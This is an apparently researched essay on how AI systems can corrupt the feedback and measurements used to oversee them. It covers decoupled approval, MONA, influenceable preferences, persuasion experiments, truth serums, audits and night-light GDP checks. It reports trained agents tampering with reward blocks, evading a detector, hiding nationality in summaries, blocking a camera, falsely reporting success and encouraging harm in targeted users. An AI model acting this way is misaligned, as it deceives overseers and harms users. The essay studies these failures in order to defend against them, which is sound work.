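We can separate c in this way because c depends on a, which the agent drew independently of k. The last factor is the sum of π(k) ∇ log π(k) over all actions, which equals the sum of ∇π(k). This sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. However large the corruption is, it therefore has no effect, on average, on what the agent learns.

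In ordinary training, k and a are the same action, so c depends on k and the separation is not valid. Suppose the policy in the example has a single setting, raising it makes working more likely, and the agent currently tampers half the time. The expected change in that setting is +0.25 with decoupled approval and −2.25 without it.

Drawing the two actions separately does not always keep them independent. Uesato and colleagues also adapted the method to Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, and found that a simple version learned to tamper in the two-action example. The two draws were independent at any given moment, but the policy changed over time. When it favoured tampering, the agent was more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering, so queries about tampering tended to coincide with the extra 10.

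They fixed this by giving more weight to ratings of actions the agent rarely asked about. With this correction, the agent preferred working more than 80 percent of the time in 98 out of 100 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction, and in none when it learned from ratings of its own actions.

### The experiment in REALab

The main test took place in REALab, where feedback reaches the agent through blocks it can move. The agent had to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small ones first.

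Uesato and colleagues used a neural network trained on the true rewards in place of a human supervisor, and did not train it to penalise tampering. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
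| Ordinary learning with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent could not influence | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval without decoupling produced most of the improvement. An agent that tries only to get a high rating for its next action has no reason to look for the blocks, but it will move them if it comes across them. Decoupling reduced tampering further, from 18 to 6 percent. It had no clear effect on the return, since the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 is within the variation between runs, and each figure averages only two runs.

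In a second task, where the supervising network did penalise tampering, both policy-gradient approval agents tampered in 1 percent of episodes. Decoupling therefore did not reduce tampering further.

The tampering detector in the table is the one an agent learned to evade by moving the blocks a little at a time. But it reduced tampering from 6 to 2 percent when Uesato and colleagues added it to the training of an agent whose reward was secure.

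A detector can still be useful for deciding whether to deploy a system, as Uesato and colleagues suggest. If developers keep it out of training, the agent cannot learn the detector's weaknesses. But this advantage will gradually disappear if the developers respond to each failed test by retraining until a version passes.

### What decoupled approval assumes

The assumption that corruption affects all queries equally fails for what Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the ratings of queries about themselves. Suppose that tampering still adds 10, but only to ratings of tampering:

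| Action taken | Rating received for working | Rating received for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 1 | 10 |

If the agent tampers on a share p of steps, the average rating is 1 for working and 10p for tampering. Training therefore favours working when the agent tampers on less than 10 percent of steps, and favours tampering above that. Uesato and colleagues suspect that some guarantee may survive if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough. The example supports this, but it also shows that decoupled approval could make an agent that already tampers often tamper more.

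Persuasion can raise the rating of one proposal without changing the ratings of others. For example, an AI might convince its supervisor that the AI should control the reservoirs, and the supervisor would then rate only that proposal more highly.

Decoupling also makes it harder for the supervisor to foresee consequences, because the supervisor often has to imagine what would follow from an action the agent never took. In REALab, the supervising network had already learned from the true rewards, an advantage that nobody supervising an AI in a real town or country has.

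Decoupled approval replaces measured outcomes with forecasts. If the supervisor wrongly believes that a cheap water filter is safe, the agent learns to install it. The supervisor could correct the forecast by observing how many people later fall ill, but would then again depend on hospital records and other channels that the agent might influence.

### Training on forecasts with language models

Some of the most worrying forms of tampering take several steps, with an early action that looks harmless and a later one that exploits it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for these cases. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by

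reward now + expected future rewards.

MONA replaces the second part with an overseer's judgement:

reward now + the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be.

The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that the agent has no incentive to influence future states or rewards. It still has an incentive to win approval for its current action, including by misleading the overseer.

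They tested the method in three settings, using the same feedback for MONA as for ordinary reinforcement learning:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which bad code could pass. With MONA, it received a lower score in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
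- **Loan applications.** A model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision based only on the summary. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.
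- **A camera.** In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the box go in. An agent trained to plan far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed in both boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one.

Farquhar and colleagues also used the loan experiment to test replacing the forecast with measured results. A fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the score of that decision served as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to signal the nationality to the fixed copy, and the cheating returned. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval has to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual consequences.

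They describe several ways to construct the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Basis for approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | Rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Rules out plans whose value the overseer cannot foresee |
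| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | May predict a high score without mentioning that it comes from cheating |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and measures the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing the cheat |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Encourages any cheating that the simulator can reproduce |
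| The agent finishes the task in reality | Has the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The safest methods are also the most restrictive. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

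However, overseers don't have to think of every good step themselves. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who recognises that a test covers an important case without having thought of writing it. It also warns that a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that contains the expected answers to the tests. Developers therefore need to divide a task into steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. A more capable agent can also do more harm in a single step.

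Heath examined how MONA performs with an imperfect overseer. In the original researchers' released data for the camera task, an ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 percent of episodes. An agent trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent of episodes. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with simple models trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. The best resulting agent also never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes.

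This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath's agents trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the results come from a single run. The agents failed at nearly everything, so they had little opportunity to cheat. With more training, they might have learned either to do the task properly or to block the camera.

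## Human reports when the system can influence people

Surveys, elections and training on a supervisor's approval all use people as measuring instruments. An AI can interfere with these measurements by influencing what people see, believe or want.

Suppose an AI manages a river, and the overseer asks residents of a nearby town whether they are satisfied. The AI could release clean water past the footbridge on the day of the survey, which changes what they see. It could persuade them that the brown water on other days is harmless, which changes what they believe. Or it could spend years providing such good indoor entertainment that they stop caring about the river, which changes what they want.

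The overseer can check what people see and believe against independent measurements. Sampling the river on other days would reveal that the clean water was staged, and a laboratory could show that the brown water is harmful. But no test can show that a resident is wrong when she says she no longer minds the brown water. Her answer is honest, and the survey correctly records what she now wants. The causal definition of tampering does not specify which of her preferences should count.

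Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on addictive games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and so easier to satisfy, and the ratings go up. Their model treats the user's "idealized preferences" before any manipulation as the true standard, but an overseer cannot observe these directly.

### Whose preferences count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem by giving a person many reward functions instead of one. Each is written R_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the state of the world, a is the AI's action, s′ is the next state, and θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as s, so the same event may be good by one of the person's reward functions and bad by another.

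In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, whose ratings are always sincere. Bob as he is now would rate this at −100. If the AI does it anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates every further showing at +100. An AI that adds up his ratings as he gives them loses 100 on the first showing, recovers it on the second and gains from the third onwards.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging such a system, and three of them lead to different conclusions about the river. Suppose the AI proposes a dam five years after it arrives. The share of residents who want the river left wild has fallen from 70 to 40 percent in that time. In similar towns without the AI, it fell from 70 to 60 percent.

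| Preferences that count | Support for a wild river | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 70% | Holds people to views they may have good reason to change |
| After exposure | 40% | Rewards the AI for changing their views |
| As they would have been without the AI | 60% | Gives the AI no credit for helping people to better views |

By majority vote, the dam goes ahead only if the preferences after exposure count.

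An AI cannot change the preferences people had before they were exposed to it, but judging it by those preferences does not remove its incentive to influence people. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrived, it would work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

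One advantage of using people's preferences after exposure is that people often understand a choice better once they have lived with it. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots comes close to using these preferences, because people compare answers after reading them. The AI can then gain by persuading the reader through flattery or by hiding information. In Bob's case, manipulation benefits the AI even if it plans only one step ahead.

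Judging outcomes by what people would have wanted without the AI allows for their views changing over time. This standard suits a system that is supposed to leave people's values alone, but not one acting as a teacher or therapist, whose purpose is to change how people think. Views can also develop badly without any AI. And the overseer has to estimate what people would have wanted, because nobody can survey the residents of a town as they would have been without the AI.

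A stricter standard would let the AI act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing under every preference they could come to have. In Bob's case, the AI would have to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no single standard can settle every case. But an overseer may not need one if all three standards in the table give the same verdict. If only people the AI has already influenced approve of a plan, the overseer has good reason to delay it.

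### Models that learned whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed, in an experiment with simulated users, how training on ratings can produce manipulation that most users never see. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and each round of training made highly rated replies more likely.

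In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs, and some rated it highly if it encouraged them to act on these urges. Even when only 2 percent of users gave high ratings for encouragement, the model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

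Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change. Williams and colleagues mixed in safety training data, up to 75 percent of the total, which improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model then stopped falsely reporting success and began talking users out of their trips.

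Real users might behave differently, and the models were small, but the result shows a weakness in surveys. If the AI manipulates 2 percent of users, an overseer who interviews 50 users at random has a 36 percent chance of missing all of them (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Any manipulated users in the sample may be among the most satisfied, because the AI selected them for giving good ratings, so the overseer would have to read the conversations as well as count the ratings.

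### How far conversation moves people

Experiments have measured how much AI systems can change people's beliefs. The largest from 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), involved 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers compared the participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

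Models moved opinion by 8.3 points when researchers told them only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point on average. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

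Training also made some models more persuasive, but the evidence conflicts on which kind works. In the 2025 experiments, training models to imitate successful conversations made no clear difference, but using a second model to choose each reply by its predicted persuasiveness made them more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), training on persuasive examples increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, and further training on preferences did not increase it more. The researchers did not preregister that study.

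The best models are more persuasive than human experts in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. The debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, but the AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a human.

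The same study has the longest follow-up so far. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. If a town's average support for a dam were 45 out of 100, such a conversation with the AI would raise it to about 58 that day, but support would be only about 47 several months later. An overseer who suspects a short campaign can therefore wait before asking. Waiting helps much less if residents talk with the AI every day, and no experiment here measures the effect of years of such contact.

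The overseer also cannot rely on people to notice when an AI misleads them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that it had lied or made things up. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

### Answers recorded before exposure

The simplest protection is to ask people what they think before the AI can reach them, and to publish a digest of their answers. This *baseline* shows how far opinion has moved. In the river town, support for a wild river fell by 30 points, but the baseline alone cannot distinguish the AI's influence from ordinary changes of mind.

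A baseline can also make influence look larger than it was. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. Each then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and had neutral conversations about four others. The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five.

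| Type of conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, even if nobody has influenced them. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle too. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check because they included both high and low first ratings, which could move in opposite directions and cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this tendency as the explanation for the changed ratings. A cleaner design would choose the direction of persuasion at random.

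The participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the participants did not notice the manipulation, but the evidence is indirect, since someone can notice an argument and still like whoever makes it.

The experiment also shows how a baseline can guide a manipulator, because the chatbot chose its direction from each person's first answer. The overseer should keep individual answers secret and publish only the digest. A baseline also covers only questions someone thought to ask. If nobody asked about the dam before the AI arrived, the overseer has to infer an answer from what people said about the river.

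### Groups the system has not reached

To measure how much of a change the AI caused, the overseer needs a comparison group that never encountered it. This group should be chosen at random, because people who avoid AI by choice probably differ from those who use it. If support for a wild river falls from 70 to 40 percent among exposed residents and from 70 to 60 percent in a random unexposed group, the AI caused 20 points of the 30-point drop, and the other 10 would have happened anyway. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the AI's effect is about 4 points.

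Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They randomly assigned 981 people to talk with ChatGPT about personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the trial, they asked participants whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal matters, and whether they would choose to talk to a human about them.

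| Daily topics | Would choose an AI, before | Would choose an AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Over the same month, the share of all participants who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. The researchers had not told the AI to make people prefer it. An overseer might use this kind of preference to decide whether a system should keep its role. Random assignment to groups links the change to what people talked about, but everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show how a month with an AI compares with a month without one. The answers also record what people said they would do, not whom they actually turned to.

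The 2026 persuasion experiments have a similar gap. Their control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, so the experiments isolate the effect of persuasion but don't measure any effect of simply talking to an AI.

Unexposed groups are becoming harder to find. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which around a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults reported using AI every day. These figures cover all AI systems rather than any particular one, but they suggest how quickly a comparison group could become contaminated.

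Suppose a share c of the supposedly unexposed group has in fact used the AI, and is affected as much as everyone else. The measured effect is then

(1 − c) × the true effect.

If the true effect is 20 points, the overseer measures 15 points when a quarter of the group is contaminated, 10 when half is, and 2 when 90 percent is. If everyone used the AI, the overseer would measure no effect.

An overseer who knows c can divide the measured effect by 1 − c to recover the true effect, but this magnifies the error too. At 90 percent contamination, a margin of error of 4 points becomes 40. Indirect exposure is even harder to correct for. Someone who has never used the AI may have friends who quote it, read news that it wrote, or live beside a river that it manages. Whole towns make better comparison groups than individuals, since most of a person's neighbours are then unexposed too. But a town that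 goes without a useful AI may be much worse off, and one town cannot avoid the effects of an AI that influences national politics.

### Judges kept apart from the people they judge

An overseer might instead protect the people who make the judgement. Christiano and colleagues sketch an ambitious version of this approach in an appendix to their report on the SmartVault. They assume the report's main problem is already solved, so that AI systems honestly answer questions about the futures they predict.

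A person today cannot judge whether the distant future is good, because it may involve ideas that nobody has yet had. But she can judge what happens to her over the next 24 hours, such as whether she eats and stays safe. The proposal builds on these small judgements:

1. The AI predicts many possible futures, and she chooses which version of herself tomorrow she would most trust to decide.
2. The AI predicts whom that version would choose, and repeats this many times. Someone in the chain may prefer another person, or even a machine.
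3. The AI picks its action today according to what it predicts the last person in the chain would think of it.

This process could reward manipulation if people judged the future they lived in, because an AI could make them easy to please. Christiano and his co-authors therefore want people in one possible future to judge a different one, using the AI's honest predictions about it. Making the people in a future content then does not improve that future's score.

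An adversary could still corrupt the judges. In one example, a person sees a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make paperclips. Five years later, she sincerely decides to devote herself to making them, and nothing in her reasoning looks wrong. But she could have seen many other advertisements that day, and she had no strong preference among them beforehand. In almost all of those other futures, she thinks the paperclip plan is bad. The proposal gives most weight to what she would conclude across all the futures that looked equally good to her. This would expose the manipulation even if no one understood how it worked.

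Averaging in this way can also give the wrong answer. Suppose people stay sane in only one mixture of gases and slowly lose their judgement in every other. An average across all possible atmospheres would then mostly reflect the conclusions of people who had gone mad. Christiano and his colleagues would correct for this by giving more weight to conditions close to those in which humans have historically lived. Someone then has to decide which conditions are close enough, and a clever adversary might try to influence that decision too.

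They call the proposal rough and say it needs much more work. It requires predictions about what other agents might have done differently, and even an honest AI may be unable to make them. Small errors could also build up along the chain, though they point out that people already face this risk whenever their choices shape who they become.

A modest version does not need such predictions. The overseer could keep a randomly chosen panel away from the AI, give its members time to deliberate, and have them judge another town's outcome. This would keep the AI from flattering or befriending them, but the AI could still influence the evidence they receive.

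### Paying people for honest answers

People with sound judgement may still hide what they think, especially if the AI is popular or controls their benefits. The overseer cannot check an opinion against a known correct answer, but can sometimes reward honest answers. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a method that gives higher scores to answers that are more common than people collectively predict.

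Each respondent answers a question and predicts what share of people will give each answer. If x is the actual share who give a respondent's answer and y is the geometric mean of the predicted shares for that answer, the respondent scores ln(x/y). Suppose 40 percent of residents say they would miss the river, but the average prediction was 25 percent. Each of those residents scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. The other 60 percent, with an average prediction of about 75 percent, each score ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. Respondents also receive a second score for accurate predictions, multiplied by a weight α.

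The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose everyone knows that either 30 or 10 percent of the town would miss the river, and at first considers these equally likely. A resident who would miss it takes her own feeling as a sign that such people are common. She now gives the 30 percent case a probability of 0.75, and predicts that 25 percent will agree with her. A resident who would not miss it predicts about 19 percent. If everyone else is honest, the answers earn these scores:

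| Answer | If 30% would miss it | If 10% would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| "I would miss it" | 0.38 | −0.66 |
| "I would not miss it" | −0.13 | 0.11 |

The resident who would miss the river expects a score of 0.75 × 0.38 − 0.25 × 0.66, or about 0.12, if she says so, and about −0.07 if she lies. Honesty gives her a higher expected score even though she believes she is in a small minority. A resident who would not miss the river also does better by being honest, with an expected score of about 0.01 compared with −0.20 for lying.

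*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) sets out the conditions for the guarantee. Respondents must start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, their opinions must be independent once the true state of the town is fixed, and the group must be large. Honesty is then an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to change strategy. The average score for answers is also higher in this equilibrium than in any other.

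*Peer prediction*, a related approach, pays people according to how well their reports predict the reports of others. It needs only one question, but according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), the organiser must already know respondents' prior beliefs. With the truth serum, the organiser can infer these from respondents' predictions of others' answers.

Tests with people give mixed results. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes questionnaires that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The serum heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these items, and paying participants by their scores made them more truthful. But *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) cites laboratory research in which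 people did not always tell the truth under peer prediction. One possible reason is that these methods have several equilibria, including some in which people report dishonestly.

### Coordinated answers and shared beliefs

Respondents can defeat the truth serum by coordinating, and they need very little organisation if they all give the same answer. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) explains that each respondent needs to look only once, anonymously, at a public source that states what to say. An AI assistant that the whole town uses could easily be that source.

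Suppose the system advises everyone to say that they would not miss the river, and to predict that 60 percent will say so. Each answer then earns ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51, while honest answers in the earlier example earn an average of only about 0.03. The poor predictions lower each person's score by 0.51 × α. If α is below 1, the group still scores higher by lying than by answering honestly. If α is 1, the group's scores always add up to zero, so lying does not reduce its total. This arrangement is not an equilibrium, because any resident could earn more by predicting 100 percent. The guarantee about honest answers compares only equilibria, so it does not cover a group that sticks to its agreement.

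A system that shapes everyone's beliefs can make their reports wrong without anyone lying. If it convinces a whole town that the brown river water is harmless, people will honestly say so and predict that their neighbours will agree. Bayesian truth serum compares answers with predictions of other people's answers, not with measurements of the water, so it cannot detect that everyone is wrong.

The AI could also change what people think others believe without changing their own opinions. If 40 percent say they are satisfied with the AI but it has led the town to expect 10 percent, that answer earns ln(4), or about 1.39, instead of 0.47. Residents who expected such a gap would then have a reason to claim satisfaction whatever they felt. Publishing accurate opinion polls causes a different problem. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes, as Prelec had, that the advantage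 of honesty shrinks towards zero as people learn how common each answer is. This happens because a resident who already knows the figures learns nothing about her neighbours' opinions from her own.

The serum also cannot detect changed preferences. If years of indoor entertainment have left almost nobody caring about the river, the residents will say so truthfully and predict one another's answers well. Their scores will be close to zero, as they would be in a town that had never cared about its river.

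## Institutions that collect and certify the evidence

A survey answer or a water sample rarely reaches the overseer directly. A statistics office, a regulator or an auditor usually decides what to measure, who may look, which record is official and what follows from a bad result. Suppose an AI runs the North water plant and wants it to look clean. It could influence each of these decisions without falsifying a single reading:

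| Decision | What the AI could do |
|---|---|
| What to measure | Persuade the regulator to test for a contaminant the plant removes well instead of one it removes badly |
| Who may look | Keep inspectors out of the oldest part of the plant for safety reasons |
| Which record is official | Persuade the regulator to adopt the cleaner of two genuine sets of samples |
| What follows from a bad result | Get the penalty reduced to a warning letter |

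In the last case the overseer still learns the truth, but the plant has little reason to change.

Officials can also learn which results are dangerous to report. In an extreme case described in the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, the Soviet Union executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because the findings were unsatisfactory.

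### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a certificate from the state regulator and could lose it for a false report, but many were probably not taking all the required samples. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

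Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
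- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits called *back-checks*, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

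Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison. The legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded it, while the back-checks found that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking unusually clean:

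| Share of particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

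Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the experiment, gives the reduction as 28 percent for air and water pollutants together. But Duflo and her co-authors found a clear fall only in water pollution. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

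The worst polluters made most of the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. These plants probably cut the most because accurate reports were more likely to bring them severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

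Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing.

The new system left other ways to influence the evidence. Plants still knew audit dates in advance and could run their pollution controls harder on those days. About 30 percent of plants submitted no report in a given year, and the dirtiest plants may have been less likely to report. The agencies that did the back-checks also took most of the measurements in the final survey, so a fault they shared could have distorted the results for both auditors' honesty and plants' emissions. The researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

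Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to plants statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now makes the assignments, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits which plant.

### Official growth figures and night lights

Gujarat's regulator wanted better information, but a national statistics office may answer to a government that benefits from a distorted figure. The overseer then needs evidence from outside the country's institutions.

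Satellites provide some evidence of economic growth, because places tend to become brighter at night as their economies grow. In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012) developed a way to combine satellite images with official growth figures. For countries with poor national accounts, the method's best estimate of growth gives the two sources roughly equal weight.

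Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, used the lights to look for exaggeration. His data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Suppose that when lights grow by a rate L, the economy truly grows by βL in every country. If democracies report growth accurately and autocracies multiply it by 1 + σ, then

reported growth in a democracy = βL, and reported growth in an autocracy = (1 + σ)βL.

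Comparing the two slopes gives σ even when true growth is unknown. Martinez estimates it at about 0.35, which means an autocracy growing at 2 percent a year reports 2.7 percent. Over 21 years, such a country would report total growth of 75 percent when the true figure was 52 percent. The official figures put five democracies among the 20 fastest-growing economies of the period, but Martinez counts ten after adjusting the figures, as he explains in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A*.

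Martinez's estimate assumes that democracies report growth accurately. Ho Fai Chan and co-authors find signs that democratic governments also overstate growth, and that their popularity tends to rise afterwards. If democracies overstated growth by 10 percent, the same gap in the lights data would mean that autocracies overstated it by about 49 percent (1.1 × 1.35 ≈ 1.49), and Martinez's estimate would be too low.

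Martinez's method also assumes that light and output are related in the same way everywhere. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) shows that the relationship varies. In small areas of Italy and the United States, a 1 percent difference in light goes with a difference of about 1 percent in economic activity. In Indonesia the figure is lower for small areas and rises towards 1 percent for larger ones. Predictions are also less accurate in the darkest places. If growth in autocracies tended to produce less light for reasons unrelated to exaggeration, their growth figures would look exaggerated even if governments reported them honestly. Martinez's best reply is that the gap persists after he accounts for many differences between countries, and is larger where governments have more to gain from exaggerating or face weaker checks.

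An average is also a poor guide to any one country. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2018), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, used night lights to weight various Chinese economic indicators. Their results were consistent with growth being higher than the official figures, whereas a general correction for autocracies would lower those figures.

The images have limits. The critical review *Lost in Translation?* points out that many economists still use data from an older, coarser satellite system. This matters more for studies of small districts than for comparisons of whole countries. Light can also fall without any fall in output. Will Dunham's news report on global changes in night lighting describes places that have gradually dimmed because of regulation and energy-efficient lamps.

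Night lights were a useful measure of GDP partly because governments had little reason to fake them. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* describes satellite images as less prone to manipulation than standard accounting data. That may change if an AI runs a country's electricity grid and people start judging it by satellite images, because it could easily keep extra lights on and would have a reason to.

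### A machine that both sides must trust

The inspector owns the instrument that measures night lights, but in nuclear disarmament the inspector often cannot use a private instrument, because measuring a warhead could reveal secrets about its design. Researchers have tried to solve this by building an *information barrier*, a device that measures the radiation from an object and shows only whether the object passes or fails.

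MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, explain that both sides have to trust the device that measures a warhead. The host, the country that owns the warhead, needs to know that the device will not leak secrets, and the inspector needs to know that it has no hidden switch that turns a fail into a pass. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), a Princeton researcher warns that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the inspection "can design a machine that always gives you a green light."

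If the inspector built the machine, the host would be the one unable to trust it. Letting both sides examine it has not worked either, because modern electronics are too complicated to check completely. Kütt and Glaser (2019) reported in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that almost thirty years of research had not produced a widely accepted device.

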